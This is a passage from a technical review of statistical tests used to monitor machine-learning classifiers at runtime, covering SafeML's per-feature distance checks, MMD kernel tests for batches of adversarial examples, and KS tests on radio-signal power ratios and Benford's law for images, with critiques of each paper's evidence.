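The most direct way to use these tests on a model's inputs is to test every feature separately, without dimension reduction. SafeML, a monitor for classifiers in safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars, works this way. *SafeML* (Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues, 2020) proposed using the KS and AD statistics and several related distances to estimate a classifier's accuracy on new inputs without labels. This is more ambitious than detecting distribution shift, and the evidence that it works is weak. Most of the published experiments compare known mistakes with the training data, which a running system cannot do without labels.

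### The procedure

Before deployment, the operator trains the classifier on a trusted dataset, checks its accuracy, and stores an empirical distribution function for each feature within each class. In use, the monitor then repeats four steps:

1. It collects new inputs in a buffer until there are enough to compare.
2. It groups them by the class the classifier predicts, because the true classes are unknown.
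3. For each class and feature, it computes the distance between the group's distribution function and the stored one.
4. It compares the distances with thresholds chosen in advance. If they are small, the system trusts the classifier. If they are slightly too large, it collects more data, and if they are far too large, it asks a person to take over.

Besides KS and AD, SafeML's options include the Kuiper distance, which adds the largest upward and downward gaps between the two distribution functions, and the Wasserstein distance, which is the area between them. All of these measures compare one feature at a time, so they cannot detect a change in how features vary together.

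### Why the distance might follow accuracy

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) treats detecting unusual inputs and detecting inputs that cause failures as separate tasks. SafeML looks for unusual inputs in order to detect those that cause failures, so it needs an argument that connects the two.

Aslansefat and colleagues start with a classifier that splits a single feature at a threshold $T$. If class 1 lies mostly below $T$, class 2 lies mostly above it, and the two are equally common, the error rate is

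$$\tfrac12\big[1-(F_1(T)-F_2(T))\big].$$

The best threshold is where the gap between the two classes' distribution functions is largest, and the error rate there is $(1-D)/2$, where $D$ is the KS distance between the classes. The SafeML paper's version leaves out the factor of one half, and its last step also drops the "1 −", which reverses the relationship. A large $D$ means that the classes are easy to tell apart. However, SafeML measures the distance between training data and new inputs, where a large value should be a bad sign, and the formula doesn't connect that distance to $D$.

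Grouping by prediction does create a weak connection. Suppose a feature has a standard deviation of 1 in both classes, with mean 0 in class A and mean 2 in class B, and the classifier predicts A for values below 1. It misses the 16% of class A values that are above 1. The stored class A values include these, but the group predicted as A does not, so the KS distance between them is 0.16, the same as the miss rate, even if the data hasn't changed since training. An ordinary KS test at the 5% level would reject every such group of 74 values or more.

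Now suppose every new input increases by 1. The classifier misclassifies half of class A, and its overall error rate rises from 16% to 26%. But the KS distance for each predicted class only rises from 0.16 to about 0.20, because many inputs cross the threshold into the other group. Without grouping by predicted class, the distance would have risen from 0 to 0.24.

Grouping does help when only the mix of classes changes. If class B becomes three times as common as class A, the error rate stays at 16% and the grouped distances don't change, but the ungrouped distance rises from 0 to 0.17.

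Since some distance between the batch and the reference is normal, the monitor should estimate how likely the batch is to come from a distribution within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the reference, as *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* describes, rather than test for exact equality.

### Synthetic data and network traffic

Aslansefat and colleagues first tried SafeML on three synthetic datasets, each with two features and two classes. They trained five kinds of classifier, converted each distance into an estimated accuracy, and compared it with the lowest accuracy the classifier reached in ten rounds of cross-validation. The errors of the estimates, in percentage points, were:

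| Classifier | XOR: KS | XOR: AD | Spiral: KS | Spiral: AD | Circle: KS | Circle: AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant | 26.4 | 39.4 | 9.9 | 27.0 | 32.9 | 41.2 |
| Decision tree | 5.9 | 0.0 | 5.6 | 14.9 | 11.4 | 16.9 |
| Nearest neighbours | 4.4 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| Support vector machine | 4.8 | 1.4 | 4.8 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Random forest | 6.6 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 2.8 |

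The KS estimate was closer to the actual accuracy in eight of the fifteen cases and the AD estimate in seven, with average errors of 8.2 and 10.2 percentage points. Both did worst on the linear discriminant, which can only separate the classes with a straight line. Its lowest accuracy on the XOR data was 51%, about the same as guessing, but the KS estimate was 77% and the AD estimate 90%. In XOR data each class occupies two diagonally opposite corners of a square, so both classes have nearly the same marginal distributions. A group of points that the classifier sorts badly therefore has marginal distributions much like those of a group it sorts well.

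The next experiment used CICIDS2017, a dataset of simulated network traffic with normal activity and attacks. Wednesday's attacks were attempts to overload a server, while Thursday's included password guessing and malicious database commands. For each day, Aslansefat and colleagues trained four kinds of classifier and repeated a random 70/30 split of the data 100 times. They showed the relation between distance and accuracy in box plots, without correlation coefficients. The Kuiper and Wasserstein distances did best on Wednesday's data. On Thursday's data, KS, Kuiper and Wasserstein did best, though with high variance. AD was not among the best on either day. They still named KS the most effective distance overall.

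The SafeML paper also reports a correlation between the distances and the class numbers for Wednesday's data. The class numbers are labels for kinds of traffic, so their order is arbitrary and the correlation is not evidence about accuracy. Because each split was random, the held-out traffic came from the same distribution as the training traffic. Training on Wednesday and testing on Thursday would have been closer to SafeML's intended use.

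Akram, Ambekar and colleagues (2022), in *StaDRe and StaDRo*, published distances and errors side by side. They applied SafeML to stock price forecasts with the Wasserstein distance, dividing the validation data into windows of 70 prices. For Google, ranking the eleven windows by distance gives the same order as ranking them by forecast error. This is limited evidence that distance tracks error, because both grew almost steadily over time, and any two upward trends would give similar rankings. For JP Morgan, the three windows with the largest distances also had the three largest errors, but the window with the smallest distance had a larger error than seven others.

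### Traffic signs, pixel by pixel

*Towards Improving Confidence in Autonomous Vehicle Software* (Aslansefat, Kabir and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to images as SafeML II. It used the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which contains photographs of 43 kinds of sign, and a neural network that classified about 98% of the test images correctly. Each image had 30 by 30 pixels in three colour channels, giving 2,700 values to compare with those at the same positions in the training images.

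They set the buffer to 15 images and looked most closely at the 60 km/h sign, which had 1,410 training images and 450 test images. The network got 435 of the test images right and 15 wrong.

The original SafeML didn't work well here. Its distances were large in the background as well as on the sign, and the Wasserstein estimates didn't track differences in accuracy between classes. This is probably because 15 values per pixel give a very noisy distribution function. When 15 images are compared with 1,410, the KS threshold at the 5% level is 0.35, so large gaps often arise by chance.

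SafeML II therefore adds a p-value to each distance. It redraws samples from the data 1,000 times (a bootstrap) to estimate how often chance alone would produce a distance that large. It keeps only the distances with p-values below 0.05. This filter removed most of the background, and the Wasserstein estimates then followed the true accuracy. The Wasserstein estimate was closest for three of the five safety-critical classes, and AD was closest for the "crossroads ahead" sign. For the "yield" sign, the lower end of a standard confidence interval for accuracy was closer than any of the distance-based estimates.

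The filter doesn't correct for the number of tests. With 2,700 tests, about 135 distances would pass by chance if nothing had changed. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) applies the Bonferroni correction when it runs one KS test per dimension. SafeML II would need more redraws to use this correction, because 1,000 are too few to resolve the tiny p-values it requires.

Comparing pixels by position also requires the signs to be aligned the same way in every image. Aslansefat and colleagues suggest using the network's inner layers to avoid this requirement. They also note that a monitor that must fill a buffer before testing may react too slowly to a sudden change.

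### Buffer size and thresholds

In SafeML II, experts set the buffer size and the thresholds. Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022) tried to calculate them in *Keep your Distance*.

They chose the buffer size by power analysis, which finds how many values are needed to detect a difference of a given size with a given probability, called the power. They measured the difference with Cohen's $d$, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation. Comparing two means at a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power takes about $16/d^2$ values per group. For data from the driving simulator CARLA, the largest number they obtained was 91. They added a margin of 30% and settled on 120, which is four seconds of driving at 30 frames per second.

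This calculation suits a test of means better than it suits KS or AD. If the spread of a feature changes but its mean doesn't, $d$ is zero and by this formula no buffer is large enough, though both tests could detect the change. The formula also underestimates how much data KS needs to detect a shift in the mean. For a shift of half a standard deviation, it gives about 63 values per group, but Engmann and Cousineau found that KS needs 92, and a 30% margin doesn't quite cover the difference. Consecutive frames are also far from independent, so the real shortfall is probably larger.

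The simulated car drove in one of three styles. The safe one stayed 30% below the speed limit and obeyed every sign, the moderate one drove at the limit and ignored half the signs, and the dangerous one drove 30% above it and ignored them all. Farhad and colleagues trained classifiers on this data and measured how far the correctly and incorrectly classified points were from a sample of the training data:

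| Classifier | KS, correct | KS, incorrect | AD, correct | AD, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.019 | 0.083 | 8.6 | 35.4 |
| Random forest | 0.034 | 0.107 | 18.6 | 56.7 |
| LSTM (a neural network for sequences) | 0.058 | 0.177 | 13.6 | 43.2 |

Both distances are three to four times as large for the incorrect points. But accuracy was about 80%, so there were about four times as many correct points as incorrect ones. The KS distance that arises by chance is proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, so the smaller group would have about twice the distance even if the two groups came from the same distribution. Because of this imbalance, Farhad and colleagues repeated the comparison with varying numbers of points from each group, and the incorrect points were always further away.

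(The AD values are not on the usual scale and can't be compared with the critical value of 2.49. As the formulas in *Goodness of Fit Tests Based on Joint Densities of Multiple Sample Statistics* (2026) show, the Cramér–von Mises statistic is the AD statistic without the tail weight. That weight is never below 4, so AD should be at least four times as large. For the correct nearest-neighbour points, however, the Cramér–von Mises value is 1,570 and the AD value 8.6.)

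The distances also grew with the number of points. The AD statistic grows with $n$ because its formula multiplies the squared gaps by it. The operator therefore has to set the threshold at the same sample size that the monitor will use.

Farhad and colleagues first set the threshold at the distance of the misclassified points, then raised it in steps of a tenth of a standard deviation, counting correct and false alarms at each step. They counted a batch as correctly classified at an accuracy of 80%, or 96 of its 120 points, and as incorrectly classified only if all 120 were wrong. These definitions make the two kinds of batch easy to tell apart. The batches with every point wrong also show that the frames were highly dependent, since independent errors at a rate of 20% would almost never produce such a batch.

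With moderate driving, they found a usable threshold for AD and the other distances but not for KS, which apparently raised false alarms about as often as correct ones. With dangerous driving, the balance between correct and false alarms was much worse.

They then returned to the traffic signs, where their network was 99.73% accurate. That left too few mistakes to study, so they treated one kind of sign as outside the model's scope, which lowered accuracy to 97.5%. The distances then completely separated the images the network classified correctly from those it got wrong. But most of the misclassified images showed the excluded sign, so the result is mainly evidence that the monitor can detect an unfamiliar kind of sign. They also computed the distances from the network's last layer instead of the pixels, so they were no longer comparing raw inputs.

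### Known mistakes and unknown ones

SafeML II compared the 15 misclassified images of the 60 km/h sign with training images of the same sign, which is possible because the test images have labels. In a moving car, each of those images would have gone into the group for the sign the classifier wrongly predicted. The 60 km/h group would contain images predicted as 60 km/h, most of them correctly.

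If 3% of the images in a group are wrong, a buffer of 15 contains about half a wrong image on average. One wrong image changes the empirical distribution function of any pixel by at most 1/15, or 0.067, so it would take at least six to reach the KS threshold of 0.35, unless sampling noise added to the difference. The monitor could therefore detect a failure that affects a large part of the buffer, such as a dirty lens, but not occasional mistakes.

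In *Q-SafeML*, Dunn, Aslansefat and Papadopoulos (2025) also compare known mistakes with correct predictions, but for classifiers that run on quantum computers. They replace KS and similar distances with quantum ones. The strongest correlation between these distances and accuracy was 0.54 across four datasets, which they say is not statistically significant. They also mention that DIN SPEC 92005, a German specification on uncertainty in machine learning, cites SafeML.

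In *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025) compare each image with training images of the class that the classifier predicted, so they use only information that a running system would have. They apply the method to platooning, in which automated vehicles follow a human-driven one at a short distance and have to read speed-limit signs. For each colour, they compute the Wasserstein distance between the image's pixel values and those of the training images, and they flag the image as unreliable if any of the three p-values is 0.01 or less.

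The flag goes into a Bayesian network, a model in which the probability of each variable can depend on other variables. The network combines the flag with the vehicle's speed, the distance to the next vehicle and the quality of the sensors to assign probabilities to six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure". For a vehicle below the recognised speed limit, the flag lowers the probability of "fully safe" from 42% to 2% and raises the probability of "critical ML failure" from 4% to 54%. The vehicle then switches to a more cautious driving mode.

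A single flag can change how the vehicle drives, so the monitor's false-alarm rate matters. Arshadizadeh and colleagues tested mainly misclassified images, so their results don't provide that rate. Two of the eight flagged cases they list were classified correctly, and they acknowledge that the monitor also misses some errors.

These tests would probably raise many false alarms. Training photographs of one sign vary in brightness, so their combined pixel values cover a wider range than those of any single photograph. A test that treats the 900 pixels of one image as independent draws from the combined values would flag nearly every image. At the 5% level, the KS test would flag any image whose KS distance from the training data exceeds 0.045. The Wasserstein test has the same problem if its bootstrap redraws pixels instead of whole images. Arshadizadeh and colleagues show that a misclassified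 image has a narrow, peaked histogram compared with the broad one of the training data, but most correctly classified images would probably have narrow histograms too.

### The record of the AD test

Work on input monitoring mentions KS much more often than AD. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) calls KS the most prominent of the classical one-dimensional tests, and *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, uses the KS statistic as its example of detecting unsafe shifts in inputs. Outside the SafeML papers, direct comparisons of AD with other tests are rare.

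In *A Representation Learning Approach to Feature Drift Detection in Wireless Networks*, Tziouvaras, Bertalanič and colleagues (2025) compare their own method, ALERT, with ten standard ones on two datasets. The main dataset contains the strength of Bluetooth signals at 25 outdoor receivers, which a model uses to locate the transmitter. The signals change between winter and spring as the trees grow leaves. The tests used 30 batches of 16,290 samples from this dataset, and ten of the batches had shifted. The second dataset, of wireless links with artificial faults, had eight batches, five of them shifted.

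| Method | Bluetooth: shifts detected | Bluetooth: false alarms | Links: shifts detected | Links: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALERT | 9 of 10 | 1 of 20 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 3 |
| Cramér–von Mises | 8 of 10 | 10 of 20 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 3 |
| AD | 5 of 10 | 9 of 20 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 3 |

On the Bluetooth data, AD raised an alarm for 50% of the shifted batches and 45% of the others, which is hardly better than chance. KS did even worse, scoring below zero on a measure that rewards correct decisions and penalises wrong ones, while AD scored 1.3 out of a maximum of 4.5.

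A false-alarm rate of 45% is far above the usual 5% for such tests, probably because of how the test was applied. If the 25 receivers were each tested separately at 5%, without a correction, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 72% for independent receivers. The transmitter also sent a signal every tenth of a second, so consecutive readings were probably not independent.

Neither this comparison nor the SafeML experiments isolate a change in the tails of a distribution, where AD should have its clearest advantage over KS. ALERT also uses KS, along with an index that compares binned data, but it applies these two measures to features learned by a small neural network as well as to the raw inputs. Those features therefore probably explain part of its lead over the plain KS test, although Tziouvaras and colleagues also tuned the network on two datasets with obvious shifts.

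## Grosse and colleagues: a kernel test on batches of adversarial examples

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, ran a single multivariate test on whole inputs, whereas SafeML tests each feature separately. For most attacks they tried, 50 adversarial examples were enough for the test to reject the null hypothesis every time. But those batches contained only adversarial examples, and some attacks changed the inputs a great deal. When the attack changed only about one pixel per image, the test failed even with 500 examples.

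### Maximum mean discrepancy

The test uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) set out in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*. It starts from a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(x,y)=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2\gamma^2}\right),$$

where $\lVert x-y\rVert$ is the distance between the two inputs across all their coordinates. The kernel is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth $\gamma$ controls how fast it falls, and a common rule sets it to the median distance between pairs of inputs.

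For $n$ reference inputs $x_i$ and a batch of $m$ inputs $y_j$, the squared MMD combines three averages:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}k(y_i,y_j)-\frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j).$$

The first term is the average similarity within the reference, the second is the average within the batch, and the third is the average between the two. If both samples come from the same distribution, inputs are about as similar between samples as within them, and the result is close to zero. Gretton and colleagues show that, with a Gaussian kernel, the MMD between two distributions is zero only if they are identical. Energy distance uses distances instead of similarities, and is twice the average distance between the samples minus the average distance within each.

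Suppose an image has two pixels, each either dark (0) or bright (1). The reference has four images with both pixels dark and four with both bright. The batch has four images with only the left pixel bright and four with only the right pixel bright. Each pixel is bright in half the images in each sample, so the KS gap is zero for each pixel.

With $\gamma^2=1/2$, the kernel is 1 for identical images, 0.368 for images that differ in one pixel and 0.135 for images that differ in both. The average similarity is 0.568 within each sample and 0.368 between them, so

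$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=0.568+0.568-2\times0.368=0.400.$$

A permutation test turns this into a p-value. There are 12,870 ways to label eight of the sixteen images "reference", and 406 of them give an MMD² of 0.400 or more. The p-value is 406/12,870, or 0.032, so the test rejects at the 5% level.

The result depends heavily on the bandwidth. With $\gamma=1$, the same sixteen images give a p-value of 0.25.

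For larger samples, the operator uses $N$ random reshuffles instead. If $b$ of them give a value at least as large as the original, the p-value is $(b+1)/(N+1)$. *Modelling phylogeny in 16S rRNA gene sequencing datasets using string-based kernels* (2022) uses this formula. *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) describes an alternative to reshuffling that is hundreds of times faster but loses a factor of about $\sqrt2$ in power.

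### The 2017 experiments

Grosse and colleagues used three datasets, but only MNIST, which contains handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, was tested on complete raw inputs. DREBIN describes 129,013 Android apps, 5,560 of them malicious, by the presence or absence of 545,333 features, which they cut to 955. The MicroRNA data contains 3,966 blood samples, 1,280 of them from breast cancer patients, and they kept five measurements per sample.

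They attacked neural networks, linear support vector machines (SVMs), decision trees and, on the MicroRNA data, logistic regression. The SVM attack, like FGSM, changes many features at once. The Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA) repeatedly picks the feature whose change most misleads the model, so it changes only a few features. The decision-tree attack changes features that the tree uses to tell two classes apart, and it alters an average of one pixel per MNIST image.

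Each test compared equal numbers of clean and adversarial inputs at the 5% level, with a Gaussian kernel and 10,000 resamplings. Grosse and colleagues counted an attack as confidently detected at a given batch size if the test rejected the null hypothesis in all 200 repetitions, which suggests a power of at least about 98.5%. On clean batches, the test accepted the null hypothesis about 95% of the time, as expected.

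| Attack | MMD on MNIST | Batch size, MNIST | Batch size, DREBIN | Batch size, MicroRNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.105 | | | |
| SVM attack | 0.524 | 10 | 10 | not run |
| FGSM | 0.603 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| JSMA | 0.14 | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| Decision-tree attack | 0.10 | not detected at 500 | 50 | 50 |

Every successful entry is 10, 50 or 100, so Grosse and colleagues probably tried only a few sizes. Where the entry is 50, a size of 20 or 30 may have been enough.

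The MMD column comes from a separate comparison with 1,000 inputs per sample. It explains the failure on decision trees, since the attack left the MMD no higher than between clean training and test images. The same comparison gave 1.02 for blurred images, more than for any attack, so an alarm from this test is not evidence that anyone has attacked the model. (The scale of these values is unclear. A Gaussian kernel never exceeds 1, so the MMD cannot exceed $\sqrt2$, but images with some pixels subsampled scored 2.159. One possible reason is a constant factor in the kernel, which, as *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) points out, changes MMD² by the same factor.)

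Some of the attacks were easy to detect. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that FGSM and the SVM attack give DREBIN features values other than 0 and 1. A check for such values would catch a single altered app. On MNIST, the FGSM step was 0.275, more than a quarter of the brightness range and about nine times the 8/255 common for colour images.

Separate KS tests on each pixel would probably have detected that attack too. Pixels near the border of an MNIST image are almost always black. If FGSM brightens one of them in half the images, the KS gap there is about 0.5, above the corrected threshold of 0.46 for 784 pixels and 50 images per sample. This result therefore doesn't show that a multivariate test was necessary.

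Grosse and colleagues also tested each class separately, grouping the adversarial examples either by their original class or by the class the model wrongly predicted. They write that grouping by predicted class works better and that grouping by original class fails completely for decision trees on MNIST. Their table shows the opposite, with 50 examples being enough for detection when grouped by original class and 500 not being enough when grouped by predicted class. If the table is right, an operator could not use the better grouping, because the operator knows only the predicted class.

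### Loss of power in high dimension

Gretton and colleagues reported that in one simulated example their test improved as the number of dimensions grew. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) argue in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* that such results depend on how the difference between the distributions changes as dimensions are added.

If two normal distributions in $d$ dimensions have independent coordinates with standard deviation $\sigma$, and their means are the origin and $(1,1,\dots,1)$, each added coordinate makes them easier to tell apart. If the second mean is instead $(1,0,\dots,0)$, the added coordinates contain only noise. Reddi and colleagues call the second comparison fair because the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how easily two distributions can be told apart, stays constant as $d$ grows. Here the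 divergence equals $\delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$, where $\delta$ is the distance between the means, so it stays at $1/(2\sigma^2)$ in the second comparison but grows as $d/(2\sigma^2)$ in the first.

For these distributions and a Gaussian kernel, they derive

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2\approx\frac{\delta^2}{\gamma^2\,(1+2\sigma^2/\gamma^2)^{d/2+1}}.$$

If $\gamma$ stays fixed, this falls exponentially with $d$. The median rule makes $\gamma$ grow like $\sqrt d$, so MMD² falls only like $1/d$, the best that any bandwidth achieves here. In their simulations, with $\delta$ fixed, power fell with dimension for every bandwidth they tried. They found the same for distributions that differed in variance and for a different kernel.

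A shrinking MMD² doesn't prove a loss of power by itself, because the noise shrinks too. With $\gamma=\sigma\sqrt d$ and $n$ inputs per sample, the noise in the estimate has a standard deviation of about $2\sqrt2/(e\,n\sqrt d)$ when nothing has changed. The ratio of signal to noise is then

$$\frac{\delta^2/(e\sigma^2d)}{2\sqrt2/(e\,n\sqrt d)}=\frac{n\,\delta^2}{2\sigma^2\sqrt{2d}},$$

so the batch has to grow like $\sqrt d$ to keep the same power. For a shift of one standard deviation in one coordinate, 80% power takes about 210 inputs per sample in 784 dimensions and about 400 in 3,072.

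Separate KS tests with the Bonferroni correction need at most about 100 inputs in either case, because their threshold grows slowly with the number of tests. But if the same total shift is spread evenly over all the coordinates, the KS tests need well over a thousand inputs, while the kernel test needs no more than before.

The attacks on MNIST fit this pattern. FGSM changes nearly every pixel, so its total change grows with the number of pixels, as in the first comparison. The decision-tree attack changes about one pixel no matter how many the image has, and the kernel test did not detect it.

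Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, repeated the experiment with smaller changes to larger images. They used CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs with 3,072 coordinates each, and six attacks that changed each coordinate by at most 0.024 to 0.078. The Gaussian-kernel test failed to detect these attacks. The researchers attributed this to the kernel, which treats all differences between pixels alike, and to its untuned bandwidth.

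They also replaced ordinary reshuffling, which requires independent inputs, with a resampling method for dependent data, because an attacker may make several adversarial examples from one photograph.

Gao and colleagues got much better results with a kernel that also compares images by the outputs of a trained classifier's second-to-last layer. This worked even when the attack targeted a different network from the one that supplied the features. MMD can therefore detect such attacks, but it needs a better measure of similarity than raw pixel distance.

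### Few adversarial examples, or only one

Grosse and colleagues argue that adversarial examples must follow a different distribution from the training data, since otherwise the model would classify them correctly. This argument holds for a whole batch, because their MNIST network misclassified 0.8% of ordinary images, so a source whose images it always misclassifies must have a different distribution.

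The argument doesn't establish how many examples a test needs, though, and no test can guarantee detection at a fixed batch size. Gretton and colleagues prove this for any batch size by constructing a source that is hard to detect. For batches of 50, the source could pick 2,500 ordinary images at random and then draw only from those. About 61% of its batches would contain no repeats, and these would be indistinguishable from ordinary batches.

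An attacker can also hide a few adversarial examples among clean inputs. If a fraction $r$ of the batch is adversarial, the MMD between the batch's distribution and the reference is $r$ times that of a fully adversarial batch, and MMD² is $r^2$ times as large. The threshold for MMD² is proportional to $1/n$, where $n$ is the sample size, so the required sample size grows by a factor of $1/r^2$. An attack that takes 50 inputs to detect when all of them are adversarial takes about 5,000 when a tenth are. Grosse and colleagues likewise found that detection became less reliable as they added clean inputs. Even when the test rejects, it doesn't identify which inputs are adversarial.

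Grosse and colleagues responded by adding an output class for adversarial examples to the classifier. They trained an ordinary model, made adversarial examples against it, and trained a new model to put those examples in the extra class. A third of the new model's training inputs were adversarial. They then attacked the new model.

On MNIST, the new model put 84% of JSMA examples and at least 99.7% of FGSM examples with a step of 0.2 or more in the extra class. Its accuracy on clean images was between 98.0% and 98.8%, compared with 99.2% for the original. It put about 0.5% of clean images in the extra class. If one input in a thousand is adversarial, this rate gives roughly five false alarms for every real detection.

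The results on the other datasets were mixed. On DREBIN, the extra class gave no protection against FGSM, but JSMA had to change 5.8 features on average instead of 2.3. On the MicroRNA data, the strongest FGSM attack still fooled logistic regression 87% of the time, but it fooled a neural network with the extra class less than 1% of the time.

Training on one attack didn't always help a model detect another. An MNIST model trained only on JSMA examples detected 97% of FGSM examples at a step of 0.275, but a model trained only on FGSM examples detected fewer than 10% of JSMA examples. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that later work found detectors of this kind unreliable against attackers who know about them.

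## Radio signals and images reduced to one hand-chosen quantity

Gao and colleagues had to compare images through the features of a trained network to detect small perturbations with a kernel test. Someone who knows the data well can sometimes choose a single number that an attack is likely to disturb, and a KS test on that number needs no correction for thousands of coordinates. *Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Learning* (Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller, 2019) uses two such numbers for radio signals, and *Benford's law* (Zago, Antonelo and colleagues, 2021) uses one for images. The radio tests take one number from each of many signals, whereas the image method takes its sample from the pixels of one image. The image method can therefore be applied to a single input, but it gives no valid p-value.

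### Peak power and entropy

A radio transmitter encodes bits by changing the phase or amplitude of a wave, which is called modulation. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller trained a neural network to recognise four modulation schemes. BPSK, QPSK and 8-PSK use two, four and eight phases, and 16QAM uses 16 combinations of phase and amplitude. In their scenario, a jammer listens for BPSK signals, which carry many control messages. A transmitter alters its signals slightly so that the jammer's network misclassifies them as another scheme, and the jammer wants to detect the alteration.

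Each signal consists of 1,024 complex samples $c_k$, or 2,048 real numbers. The peak-to-average power ratio (PAPR) reduces them to one:

$$\mathrm{PAPR}=\frac{\max_k|c_k|^2}{\frac{1}{1024}\sum_k|c_k|^2}.$$

Four samples with amplitudes 1, 1, 1 and 2, for example, have an average power of 1.75 and a peak power of 4, so their peak-to-average power ratio is 2.29. The ratio doesn't change if every sample becomes ten times weaker, so it doesn't depend on how far away the transmitter is. Echoes can change it, because delayed copies of the signal add up.

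The second number is the entropy of the network's softmax vector,

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i,$$

which is 0 when the network is certain and $\ln 4=1.39$ when it gives all four schemes equal probability. Unlike the confidence score, it uses every probability in the vector. (The paper's formula leaves out the minus sign, but this doesn't affect the size of a KS gap.)

The attack was FGSM with a step of 0.1. It lowered the network's accuracy from 99.88% to 48.15%. A second network, which had also trained on adversarial examples, fell from 99.91% to 76.59%. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller then ran two-sample KS tests between clean and adversarial signals, with 50 or 200 signals on each side. As a control, they compared two sets of clean signals. The p-values were:

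| Quantity | Modulation | Clean vs. adversarial, 50 | Clean vs. clean, 50 | Clean vs. adversarial, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAPR | BPSK | 0.00003 | 0.0044 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| PAPR | QPSK | 0.0004 | 0.24 | 0.00006 |
| PAPR | 8-PSK | 0.00007 | 0.36 | 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| PAPR | 16QAM | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.014 |
| Entropy | BPSK | 1.4 × 10⁻²² | 0.67 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸¹ |
| Entropy | QPSK | 1.8 × 10⁻²² | 0.36 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶⁸ |
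| Entropy | 8-PSK | 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.16 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶¹ |
| Entropy | 16QAM | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.02 | 1.0 × 10⁻²² |

Entropy separates the signals much better. With 50 clean and 50 adversarial signals, a p-value near 10⁻²² means the KS gap is close to 1, so the two sets of entropies hardly overlap. For 16QAM the gap is about 0.5.

The PAPR test failed on 16QAM with 50 signals. The p-value at 200 signals corresponds to a gap of about 0.16, which is above the 5% threshold for 200 signals per side (0.14) but well below the threshold for 50 (0.27). Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller suggest that 16QAM needs more than 1,024 samples per signal for a stable PAPR.

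When both sets come from the same distribution, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the sample size, so they are wrong to write that the control values should ideally be close to 1, and closer for larger sets. They also divide each adversarial p-value by its control and wrongly treat the result, 47% for 16QAM, as the probability that the two sets share a distribution. The controls can show whether the test raises too many false alarms. Two of the eight controls at 50 signals are below 0.05, which would happen by chance about 6% of the time.

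### Weaker attacks on radio signals

Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller tested only one attack strength. A weaker attack would make the PAPR test less sensitive if the test groups signals by their true modulation. For example, a signal with an average power of 1 and a peak amplitude of 1.5 has a PAPR of 2.25. Moving both components of the peak sample by 0.1 can raise its amplitude by 0.14 and the PAPR to about 2.7. For small steps, the change in PAPR and the KS gap are both proportional to the step, so halving the step makes the required batch about four times as large.

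But a running system groups signals by predicted modulation, which helps the test. If the network mistakes a BPSK signal for QPSK, a BPSK power ratio enters the QPSK group, however small the alteration was. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller grouped adversarial signals this way when they tested their full dataset, and got p-values between 10⁻⁵¹ and 10⁻¹¹.

A weaker attack may be easier to detect from entropy, as long as it succeeds. An alteration just large enough to change the predicted class leaves the top two classes with nearly equal probability. If the other two classes have almost no probability, the entropy is about $\ln 2=0.69$, while clean signals have entropy near zero. The attack is harder to detect if the attacker keeps altering the signal until the network is confident in the wrong class, because the entropy then falls again.

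Ordinary distortion on the way to the receiver could also make the network less certain and cause false alarms. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller expect this distortion to affect the entropy test but did not measure how much.

### First digits of an image gradient

In many collections of measurements, such as the lengths of rivers, more values begin with 1 than with any other digit. Benford's law gives the share that begin with the digit $d$ as

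$$P(d)=\log_{10}\left(1+\frac1d\right),$$

which is 30.1% for 1, 17.6% for 2 and 4.6% for 9. A value begins with $d$ when the fractional part of its base-10 logarithm lies between $\log_{10}d$ and $\log_{10}(d+1)$. The law therefore holds exactly if this fractional part is uniform between 0 and 1, and data that range smoothly over several powers of ten often come close.

Raw pixel values rarely follow Benford's law, but differences between neighbouring pixels in photographs often do. Zago and colleagues therefore process each image in three steps:

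1. They compute a gradient at each pixel from the 3 by 3 patch around it. The horizontal part $G_x$ is the right column minus the left, with weights 1, 2 and 1, and the vertical part $G_y$ is the bottom row minus the top. The gradient is $\sqrt{G_x^2+G_y^2}$.
2. They take the first digit of every gradient and compute the share of each digit from 1 to 9.
3. They compute the KS distance between these shares and Benford's law. The Benford shares up to $d$ add up to $\log_{10}(1+d)$, so the distance is

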